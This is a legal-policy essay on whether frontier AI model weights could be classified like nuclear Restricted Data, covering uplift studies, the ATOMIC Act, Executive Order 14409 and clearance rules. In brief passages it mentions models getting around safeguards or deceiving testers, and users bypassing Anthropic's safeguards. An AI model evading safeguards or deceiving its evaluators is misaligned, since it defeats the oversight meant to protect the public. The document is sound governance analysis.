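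After a year of tests on Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company had started using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic.

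The NNSA couldn't give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on made-up prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

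These figures are encouraging, but the test was small. They imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, so if there were around 300 in total, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 9 percent chance of flagging none of those 80. Real users have far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

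Anthropic found that, in real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is a good sign, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, and a careful spy would presumably ask less suspicious questions.

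Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is much more sceptical. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI*, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a mixture of magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a strong objection if the worry is that a model will recite secrets, but a weaker one if a model can work them out from public physics, as Phillips did on paper. It also doesn't address a model's ability to explain public material to a beginner.

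The classifier looks for worrying conversations, whether or not they contain Restricted Data. Still, a developer accused of having reason to expect harm could cite a tool like this as evidence that it had taken care. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could copy it. Zhang and Henderson worry about developers outside the Forum. They write that private conversations with the government might work for a few large companies, but smaller ones need a clear process too.

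### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, want the testing programme to outlast these private arrangements. Maloy introduced their bill, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, as H.R. 9965 on 27 July 2026. It does not appear to have gone any further.

The ATOMIC Act would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the national laboratories would test whether advanced systems generate sensitive nuclear information, get around safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for their trade secrets. The department would report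 to Congress within a year, recommend whether more legislation is needed, and update the report annually for the program's seven years.

Deseret News reports that under the bill, a model would cause an "AI nuclear incident" by generating Restricted Data or by giving technical help likely to serve the unlawful development of a nuclear weapon. The sponsors evidently think a model can produce Restricted Data, which supports Zhang and Henderson's view of outputs. But the published descriptions of the bill don't mention making any weights secret or letting the department block a release. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told the newspaper that the programme is "not putting guardrails on it" and that Congress would discuss guardrails later.

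The programme would cover only the largest developers. Jacobs's office describes them as companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, and Deseret News also mentions a threshold of 10^26 training operations. When the newspaper asked about smaller companies, Caprio said that testing the largest models would effectively test many others, because smaller developers train on those models' answers. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This isn't very convincing, because a derived model may lack the original's safeguards and its developer may have added other training data. The bill would therefore do little about a small company that publishes its weights, the case that worries Zhang and Henderson most.

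The NNSA might also need more money. Congress has already limited how the agency spends money on AI research. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an outside body can use NNSA resources for a national security AI programme if the agency recovers its full costs and the work doesn't interfere with its nuclear missions.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

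Zhang and Henderson also argue that states may be unable to regulate nuclear information, because the Atomic Energy Act already controls it and has no savings clause (a provision that preserves state law). Under the doctrine of field preemption, states can't regulate a subject that Congress has reserved entirely for the federal government.

Zhang and Henderson cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers of large models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Critics said national security was a matter for the federal government. Zhang and Henderson think the critics may have been right about the law, at least for the nuclear part of the bill.

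The claim about the Act's savings clause is too simple. Section 274 preserves states' authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, but the section is about sharing regulation with the states and doesn't mention secrets. The Supreme Court has also left states more room than the term "field preemption" suggests. In 1983 it let California block new nuclear plants on economic grounds, and in 1984 it allowed an Oklahoma jury to award punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company after plutonium contaminated an employee. A state law that made AI developers pay for a catastrophe looks more like the Oklahoma case than like a rule about secrets.

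Preemption is more plausible for a state law that deals with the information itself. If a state required developers to publish the results of testing their models' nuclear capabilities, complying could mean publishing Restricted Data, and federal law would then preempt the requirement. This would not affect the parts of a state law on biological and chemical weapons.

### Biological and chemical weapons

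There is no born-secret rule for biology or chemistry. The government can classify its own research on biological defence, but if a university biologist works out how to make a virus spread more easily, no statute makes her result secret. The main federal rules on pathogens apply to materials. Laboratories must register with the government before they hold certain dangerous organisms, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, or certain toxins and genetic material, and their staff must pass security checks. Someone who has only a written description of these materials, or a model that can produce one, doesn't have to register.

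Section 842(p) of Title 18 makes it a federal crime to distribute information about making weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical ones, but only if the person intends it to further a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it that way. This would apply to someone who coached a terrorist, but rarely to a company that released a model to millions of strangers.

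Export controls come closest to filling the gap. They cover technical information about many biological and chemical items, including information that a private company creates, and the Just Security article argues that they already apply to what models write. But whether a company needs a licence depends on who and where the user is, and users can lie about both. For example, a company may be allowed to send information to a Canadian in Canada but not to a Russian in Russia. According to the article, companies probably can't check each answer reliably, and probably can't block every controlled subject without severely limiting their models.

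The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further and applied export controls to whole models. The department claimed that it could control an AI model as an item and that giving someone access to a model is an export, and Mayer Brown (2026) describes both claims as novel. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts the second claim because users never see the weights. It also notes that the order restricted foreign nationals from every country, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

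HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the government's new pre-release review as voluntary in name but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If that is right, a developer whose model gave serious help with a biological weapon would face considerable pressure to cooperate, even if the law did not require it.

Export controls would be a poor substitute for a born-secret rule on open-weight models. They generally exempt information and software published without restriction, whereas Restricted Data remains classified even after publication. A developer might therefore need a licence to offer its weights to selected foreign customers but not to post them online for everyone.

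## Deciding which models are covered and when secrecy ends

Existing law probably covers few AI models, so a born-secret regime for AI would need a new statute that defines which models it covers. The drafters could define the category by subject, as the Atomic Energy Act does. They could also define it by uplift, measured either over a fixed baseline, such as a person who has a search engine but no AI, or over everything the public can already use, including other AI models. These definitions would cover very different sets of models.

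### Three definitions and four models

A subject definition would make weights secret if they contained, or could produce, information about designing, making or using nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. As with Restricted Data, nobody would need to test anything. But developers train nearly every general model on chemistry textbooks, histories of the Manhattan Project and news reports about nerve agents, so the definition would cover almost all general models, including many that would be no use to anyone trying to build a weapon. The Act's definition is broad too, but the Energy Department has spent decades writing guides to which nuclear facts matter, and nobody has written one for the parts of a model.

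An uplift definition needs a trial in which testers give one group the model and another only a search engine, set both groups the same task and compare the results. If the baseline stays fixed, a model that falls under the law in 2026 will still do so in 2030, even if by then anyone can download something better.

The moving baseline measures what a model adds to what the public already has. This comes closest to what matters for security, because keeping a file secret does little good when anyone can download an equally helpful one for free. Researchers don't always separate it from the fixed baseline. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define "material uplift" as the gain over what people could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological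 and nuclear.) That sounds like the moving baseline, but their control group had only a traditional search engine. Public tools now include open-weight models, and a control group that could use one might have done better, reducing the measured uplift.

The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical models. The first is a general frontier model that a company sells as a chatbot. The second is a small model trained on genetic and protein sequences, which can't hold a conversation. The third is a frontier model whose developer has removed its weapons knowledge, and the fourth is an open-weight model that people have been downloading for a year.

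| Model | Subject | Uplift over a search engine | Uplift over everything public |
|---|---|---|---|
| General frontier model | Covered, like nearly all general models | Covered if a trial shows a clear gain | Covered only while it is well ahead of public models |
| Small biology model | Unclear, since it holds sequences and no instructions | Probably not covered if the testers are novices, perhaps covered if they are experts | The same, unless a similar model is already public |
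| Frontier model with weapons knowledge removed | Probably not covered | Depends on what users can do with the model's general science | Less likely to be covered |
| Open-weight model already released | Covered, though anyone may have a copy | Covered if a trial shows a clear gain | Not covered, because it is part of the baseline |

The subject definition works poorly for the model with its weapons knowledge removed. A developer can delete every document about nerve agents from the training data and still leave the model with all of organic chemistry. A user can also paste in a scientific paper, or connect the model to a search tool, and ask it to explain the material. Under a definition based only on what the weights contain, this model would be cleared without anyone checking whether it helps with weapons work.

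The open-weight model would be secret under both the subject definition and the fixed baseline, even though thousands of people already have the file. The moving baseline avoids this, but it also lets any developer, including a foreign one, raise the baseline for everybody by publishing a model. It can also miss gradual change. Each new public model may be only slightly better than the last, but the total gain over two or three years could be very large.

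A sensible statute might use the fixed baseline to identify which models are dangerous enough to need a decision, and the moving baseline to judge whether secrecy could still achieve anything.

### Born secret or found secret

All the uplift definitions share a more basic problem. A physicist doing a calculation about nuclear explosives knows its subject from the start because she chose it. A developer training a general model sees an error score fall but can't tell from it whether the model has become able to help someone grow a pathogen. The developer finds out by testing the model afterwards, if at all, so the weights would be identified as secret only after testing rather than at creation.

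Congress could get around this legally by declaring that the weights were secret from the moment they had the ability, regardless of when anyone discovered it. But by the time a test revealed the ability, the developer might have copied the weights to several data centres and let hundreds of staff use the model. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the best unreleased models were about two months ahead of the public ones, and describes companies using such models internally for months. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

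If the law punished this ordinary use, developers would commit crimes without any way of knowing it, which raises a constitutional vagueness problem. If the law excused it, secrecy would in practice begin when the model was tested.

It is also hard to say when a model is born, because its weights change continually during training and the company typically saves many copies along the way. The model might become weapons-capable between two of those copies, or only later, when the developer trains it to follow instructions. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Someone may later find a better way of prompting it, or give it new tools, so a model that passed in March could fail in September with the same weights, which the developer may have published by then.

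The Energy Department's exception for isotope separation also delays secrecy until the work shows promise. Isotope researchers can see that promise in their own results, but the developers of a dangerous AI model may recognise the danger only after others do.

### Screens and presumptions

The obvious fix is to treat any model above some screening threshold as secret until a test clears it, but that threshold is hard to choose. The idea has a precedent in the Energy Department, which already presumes some new nuclear information is classified until an official decides whether it should be.

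Size is the easiest criterion to apply. Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before they start it, so a size rule could apply from the first day. Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) discusses the thresholds lawmakers have used. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. California, New York and Illinois also define covered models by computing power, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026).

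De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, calls computing power "a screen, not a definition of risk". She notes that developers can design a training run to stay just under the threshold, that better algorithms get more ability from the same computing power each year, and that further training after the main run can add a lot of ability with little computing power. She is right, but for a born-secret rule, a screen that catches too many models is less worrying than one that misses a dangerous model, provided the presumption of secrecy doesn't last long.

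A screen based on size would miss small biology models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI tried to address this with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A born-secret statute could revive the idea, but a low threshold would also classify many university models that design enzymes or vaccines, at least briefly.

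A capability screen would use quick tests instead of model size. The developer would test the model on written problems in virology or chemistry, and a high enough score would trigger the presumption. A study by Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon, gives some idea of how often such a screen would be wrong. By one measure, the model they tested gave expert-quality instructions in all four domains, but the full trial confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. A screen based on instruction quality would therefore have flagged three domains where the trial did not confirm uplift.

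The only uplift the study confirmed was for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A statute limited to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would therefore miss it. The Atomic Energy Act's definition doesn't obviously include radiological weapons either, unless they use special nuclear material.

The presumption would need a time limit, and Congress would have to decide what happens when it runs out. De Mooy, writing about pre-release review, wants a maximum period after which a model is released by default unless the government invokes a specific legal power to keep restricting it. That seems right for a model covered only because of its size, since size is weak evidence of danger. Release by default is harder to defend for a model that has failed a capability screen, because a weapons-capable model could then be released just because the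 testing agency had a backlog.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. A statutory presumption would make such caution compulsory for models above the screen. A dangerous model below the screen would still become secret only after someone tested it, so the presumption would not make every weapons-capable model secret from birth.

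### Help for novices, experts and states

Uplift also depends on who uses the model, and the small biology model might help a virologist more than a novice. If a statute specified only "significant uplift", testers would choose the test subjects, and that choice could determine the result.

Gupta and colleagues take unusual care in measuring how much a model helps novices plan attacks. Their chemistry and biology novices have passed at least one relevant college course but have not finished a degree in the subject, and their nuclear novices have taken zero to two courses in nuclear science. Participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group worked without the model, one used it from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them.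 This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one.

The study still measures plans, and someone with a good plan is far from having a weapon. Its nuclear scenario covered acquiring and smuggling material but left out design and manufacture, the core of Restricted Data. A null result in that domain would therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can help someone design a bomb.

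The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, this laboratory trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together served as a proxy for the skills needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

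The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. About four people in one group and five in the other finished, so a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models are also old by now. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND experiment with similar limits, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a model from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

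On this evidence, a statute that covered only models proven to give novices uplift in the laboratory would probably have covered none from that period. A law that covered any model whose developer could not rule out uplift would have covered several. Who carries the burden of proof would therefore matter as much as how the law defines a covered model.

For more skilled people, much of the evidence comes from the developers' own judgements. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

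These two statements are consistent, because a model can help skilled people a great deal without helping them create something new. But whether a secrecy law covered Mythos 5 would depend on a few words in the statute. A law that covered "significant uplift" to anyone would apply to the model by Anthropic's own account, while a law that copied CB-2 would not. Testing without safeguards is the right approach for a rule on weights, since a thief could train the safeguards away. But the company is judging its own product, and a secrecy law would need government testers instead.

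No published trial appears to have measured uplift to a state weapons programme, and one would be very hard to run. The testers would need weapons scientists as participants, a realistic picture of what a particular country already knows, and a way to measure how many years a model might save. The results would probably be classified.

This is a serious gap, because the strongest argument for secrecy concerns theft by foreign intelligence services. A state that steals a model has its own physicists and biologists, so it hardly matters in that case whether the model helps novices. Novice uplift matters far more if someone publishes the weights. A careful statute would therefore limit publication once a model passes a threshold for novice uplift, and require protection against spies once it passes a threshold for expert or state uplift. At present nobody could apply the state threshold with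 much confidence.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

The government has already begun to sort models by their abilities. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several departments to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

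Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order says that its section on the framework does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models.

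The order is about hacking and does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so its test would miss a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking. The America First Policy Institute suggests developing similar benchmarks for areas such as biological weapons once models become advanced enough in those areas. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September does name these hazards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls in areas including biosecurity and chemical threats. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December they committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

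Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they can't stop the NSA from assessing it. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the agency may or may not tell a developer the result. A voluntary scheme can work without that notice, but a born-secret law could not, because a company can't protect a secret it doesn't know about.

De Mooy suggests a better arrangement, borrowed from export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. She argues that it should do the same for AI, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. A born-secret law needs this predictability more than a voluntary review does. The published trigger could be fairly crude if the secret tests that followed were good.

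The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes reports that it applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. A source familiar with the briefing told her that neither term had a clear definition. "National security risk" might include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order, but outsiders can't check. Officials reportedly asked for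 models as close to launch as possible, which means the government would see them at the end of development, whereas born-secret classification would apply from creation.

One reported provision resembles temporary secrecy. During the 30-day review, companies would hold the model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit their own employees' use of it. A born-secret presumption would require similar restrictions, but here the companies would have agreed to them.

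Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This omission is strange if the concern is weapons, because publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in early August that officials were considering including them.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to make the government disclose the framework and the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages that month, which the AI critic Gary Marcus found almost entirely redacted (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The pages showed little except that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer,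 Ethan Klein, were involved in the correspondence.

Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce the key documents. Their letter of 30 October listed 30 records totaling 60 pages, all of which they withheld. One was a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited national security among its reasons for withholding it, which appears to conflict with the August report that the framework was unclassified.

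Under the order, models are labeled only after they are tested, so the one scheme the government has built is a "found" regime. It covers only cyber capability and models whose developers cooperate, and the label does not classify the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers refuse to take part or officials write the criteria too narrowly. A statute could deal with the refusals, but Congress would find the criteria just as hard to write.

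### Derived models

Developers constantly make new models from old ones by training a model further, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or training a smaller model on its answers. Under ordinary classification, a document that repeats a secret is itself secret. Models would need a more complicated rule, because a derived model may have lost the dangerous ability, kept it or gained a new one.

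A compressed copy of a secret model does nearly everything the original does, so a statute could safely treat it as secret too. The statute could also sensibly presume that a model trained further from secret weights is secret, even if that training was meant to make it refuse dangerous requests, since a thief could undo the training.

The America First Policy Institute describes Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two June models, as a version of the other, Mythos 5, with reduced capabilities in cyber, biology and other areas. If a born-secret law covered Mythos 5 and everything made from it, Fable 5 would be secret too, although Anthropic made it for the general public. Congress would need a procedure for clearing reduced versions, like the one officials use to release a report with the secret passages removed. Testers would have to determine whether the dangerous capabilities were gone from the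 weights or only blocked by safeguards. The institute says officials imposed the June export order after learning that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

It is harder to decide whether the rule should cover models trained on a secret model's answers. Their developers can collect those answers by sending many questions to the public service, without access to the secret weights. But making every such model secret would extend the rule too far. People post AI answers online, and later models train on that text, so a developer's weights could become secret because its training data included a blog post that contained such answers.

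A narrower rule might cover only models that a developer deliberately trained on a secret model's answers about the dangerous subjects. All other models would go through the ordinary screen. This rule would leave some gaps, particularly abroad, where American secrecy law would have little force. Deliberate training would also be difficult to prove, since a developer could say that it had collected the answers from public websites.

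Further training can also make a harmless model dangerous. A graduate student could download a harmless open-weight model and train it on virology data using very little computing power, and the result might be weapons-capable. Like the physicist without a clearance, the student would have created a secret, but the physicist knew her work was about bombs, and the student might not know the model could help make weapons. The model would also fall far below the size screen. A statute could require a test when someone trains a model further on listed kinds of biological data, but that would put a federal duty on a lot of ordinary academic work.

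### Ending secrecy

Restricted Data has no expiry date, which is tolerable for a bomb design that may remain dangerous for decades. A model's weights lose their value much faster, and the reason for hiding them weakens as they do. Nolan describes the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. If secrecy never expired, an American company could be forbidden to publish a model worse than one anyone could download from China.

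The Act requires two departments to agree on decisions about military information, an arrangement that would be slow with three kinds of weapon involved. Executive Order 14409 is more practical because one official decides and must consult the others. The NSA is an odd choice for biology, however, and Congress would probably prefer an agency that could draw on the weapons laboratories for nuclear questions and on health and defence scientists for the rest. De Mooy wants developers to get written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. Both would be valuable because the agency that tests a model may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

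The Act's "undue risk" standard for declassification would be difficult to apply to weights, because officials would have to weigh the risk against benefits in medicine, software and many other fields unrelated to weapons. No nuclear document has ever offered so many benefits to weigh against its risk. Two officials could look at the same test results and reasonably disagree about whether the risk was undue.

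An equivalence test would be clearer. Secrecy would end when a publicly available model gave as much weapons uplift as the secret one. This applies the moving baseline to when secrecy ends, and it fits secrecy's purpose. However, if a foreign developer trained an open-weight model on the answers of a secret American one, the copying could end the original's secrecy. Models with equal weapons uplift could also differ in other ways, and the secret one might be much better at hacking.

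If officials declassified a model because a public one was equally capable, they would reveal that the public model was weapons-capable, and roughly how capable. The Energy Department's no-comment rule avoids such disclosures for nuclear information. The government could declassify a model without giving its reason, but observers would soon learn to guess why.

Testing takes time as well. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models it tested. If officials needed a trial like that each time they considered ending a model's secrecy, rivals would usually have caught up before they decided. Officials would have to rely on quicker, less accurate tests, such as written problems or expert reviews of the model's answers.

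The government can approve a model's release quickly. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites a report that officials approved a broad launch twelve days later, on 8 July. But OpenAI was only selling access to the model, and officials would have reason to be much more careful about approving the release of weights that a company could then publish.

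Secrecy for a fixed term would suit weights better than either of the Act's extremes, secrecy with no end date or a full declassification review. Congress could make the weights secret for, say, six months, and let the agency renew the term only if a new test showed that the model was still well ahead of anything public. If some terms simply lapsed, outsiders could not infer anything about rival models from the end of a term. A fixed term would also require the government to justify continued secrecy. However, an overworked agency might let a dangerous model out by missing a renewal date. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a senior official to sign each release, but an official who never signed would make secrecy indefinite again.

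## The clearances and secure facilities an AI company would need

An AI company that trained a covered model would hold a secret it had created, and Congress would have to decide who could work with the weights and where the company could keep them. Two sets of rules already govern access and storage for Restricted Data. Part 1016 of the Energy Department's regulations covers companies that hold access permits, and Part 117 of the Defense Department's regulations, known as the industrial security rule, covers contractors doing classified work.

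As written, neither Part 1016 nor the industrial security rule would reach most AI companies. Part 1016 applies to Restricted Data that a company receives or develops under a permit, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) excludes weapons design from the permit scheme. The industrial security rule covers Restricted Data in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement to this rule*, which applies its requirements through contracts. A company that trained a weapons-capable model with its investors' money might have neither a permit nor a contract, so the new statute would have to bind it directly.

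Companies have rarely used the permit route. The Department of Energy's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017), which revised Part 1016, put the historical number of permit holders at between zero and five, and nobody commented on the draft. The rules are a good guide to what the government expects of a private company holding nuclear secrets, but there is little experience to show how well such a company meets those expectations.

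### Applying the nuclear rules to a developer

To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance and a job that requires the information. The Q clearance follows a full background investigation and can cover Restricted Data up to Top Secret. The L clearance follows a lighter investigation and covers Restricted Data only at Confidential, the lowest classification level. Officials would be very unlikely to classify the weights of a weapons-capable model that low, so the staff who handled them would probably need a Q.

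The second condition, need-to-know, would change daily life at an AI company more than the first. Researchers at a young technology company tend to share code and results widely. Under the nuclear rules, a cleared engineer could not open a secret model just out of curiosity. People cleared for access to Restricted Data must also submit for review any writing that might contain it, even after a project ends and even if they drew only on published sources. A cleared safety researcher who wrote a paper about testing models for nuclear knowledge would have to send it to the government before publishing it.

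The rules for buildings are designed for secrets that the government owns and can withhold until a site is ready. A permit holder gets no access until the Energy Department has approved its written security procedures and staff training and has surveyed the site. A born-secret model would exist before the department had done any of this. The statute would have to either require approval before a large training run began, which fits a screen based on computing power, or give the company a grace period to hold the secret in an unapproved building.

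Documents can go in an approved safe or vault. For anything too large for that, Part 1016 requires a "security area", with a physical barrier, a cleared person at every unlocked entrance during working hours, and patrols, posted guards or an approved alarm system at night. A data centre could meet these conditions fairly easily, since large ones already have fences and guards. Staffing would be harder, because the people who replace failed chips and disks at all hours would need clearances or escorts. The department must also approve how a company destroys electronic secrets, so the company couldn't send a faulty disk that had held weights back to its manufacturer.

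AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) suggests a stricter standard, the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). A SCIF is a sealed room or building with armed guards, computers cut off from outside networks, and a ban on phones and fitness trackers. The government created the SCIF standard for intelligence material, and Part 1016 does not require SCIFs for Restricted Data, but Congress could apply either standard to AI companies.

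The Code of Federal Regulations' *Storage, use, processing, transmission and destruction of classified information on computers* (2017) requires Energy Department approval for any computer, network or mobile device that stores, uses, processes or transmits Restricted Data. The detailed rules are in requirements from the department's chief information officer and in its internal orders, such as Order 471.6 on information security and Order 472.2 on personnel security, which bind its staff and contractors.

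That approval would affect nearly everything an AI company does with a model. Developers copy weights between data centres, often ones that belong to cloud companies. Under the nuclear rules, the network link would need approval, the recipient would need a clearance and an approved site, and the company would have to log access to every Secret copy, including electronic ones. A developer that rented computers from three cloud providers would need all three to be cleared. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already run classified services for the government, but in separate facilities from the ones their ordinary customers use.

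Foreign ownership can also be an obstacle, and a company can't remove it by building secure facilities. A permit applicant must be organised under American law and disclose any foreign control. Companies owned, controlled or dominated by certain listed countries or their citizens cannot apply. For isotope separation, the most sensitive category open to permit holders, the applicant must have no foreign ownership, control or influence. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Minority stakes like these don't usually bar a defence contractor, but officials may insist on arrangements that keep the investor away from classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared contractors, aims to finish vetting a company and its foreign ownership within 14 days in 90 percent of cases, and to have any required arrangements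 in place within 45 days on average. A company with dozens of foreign funds among its shareholders might well take longer.

Offices abroad would be harder to accommodate, because no one may export Restricted Data without the Energy Department's authorisation, and contractors may share it with another nation only under a formal agreement between governments. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. Britain has had a nuclear agreement with the United States since 1958, but it serves the two governments' defence programmes and was not written for a company's research staff.

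Finally, the department may inspect the premises, records and procedures of anyone subject to Part 1016 whenever it thinks necessary, and contractors must report every unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. Its own contractors also face civil fines for breaking the security rules. Within the limits of contracts and state law, an AI company can currently decide whether to tell anyone about a security failure, so compulsory reporting might be the cheapest improvement on this list.

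### A company of 3,000 staff

The number of people who would need a clearance depends on what counts as access. The industrial security rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". This definition works for documents but gives odd results for model weights. An engineer who copies a file of a trillion numbers learns nothing about weapons from looking at it, while a colleague who has never seen the file could learn a good deal by asking the model questions. A sensible statute would cover anyone who can copy the weights or question the model without its safeguards, but far more people would then need clearances.

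The table covers a hypothetical company with 3,000 staff. It assumes that 30 percent of staff are not US citizens and that the company replaces a fifth of its cleared staff each year. The 243-day wait for a clearance is the only figure that does not rest on assumptions.

| Who needs a clearance | Staff (assumed) | Not US citizens | Citizens to clear at the start | New hires waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
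| Only people who can copy or alter the weights | 150 | 45 | 105 | 20 |
| All researchers and engineers who work on the model or question it without safeguards | 1,200 | 360 | 840 | 160 |
| Everyone who uses the model at work | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 400 |

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study of weight security, supports something like the first row. He told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs would not need direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, and that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. But he was talking about preventing theft of the weights. If the law is also meant to keep the model's knowledge about weapons from uncleared people, the second row is more realistic, unless the company gives most of its staff a version with the safeguards on and the government accepts that version as safe.

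The share of non-citizens is the least reliable number. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, but it counts people by where they took their first degree. Some of them have since become American citizens, others work outside the United States, and the figure leaves out researchers from India, Europe and other places. If the share were 20 percent, the second row would have 240 non-citizens, and at 50 percent it would have 600. The government can give a foreign citizen a "limited access authorisation" in rare cases, but this does not cover Restricted Data. Permanent residents generally have to wait five years to apply for citizenship, so most of these employees would have to move to other work or to another employer, in some cases one in China.

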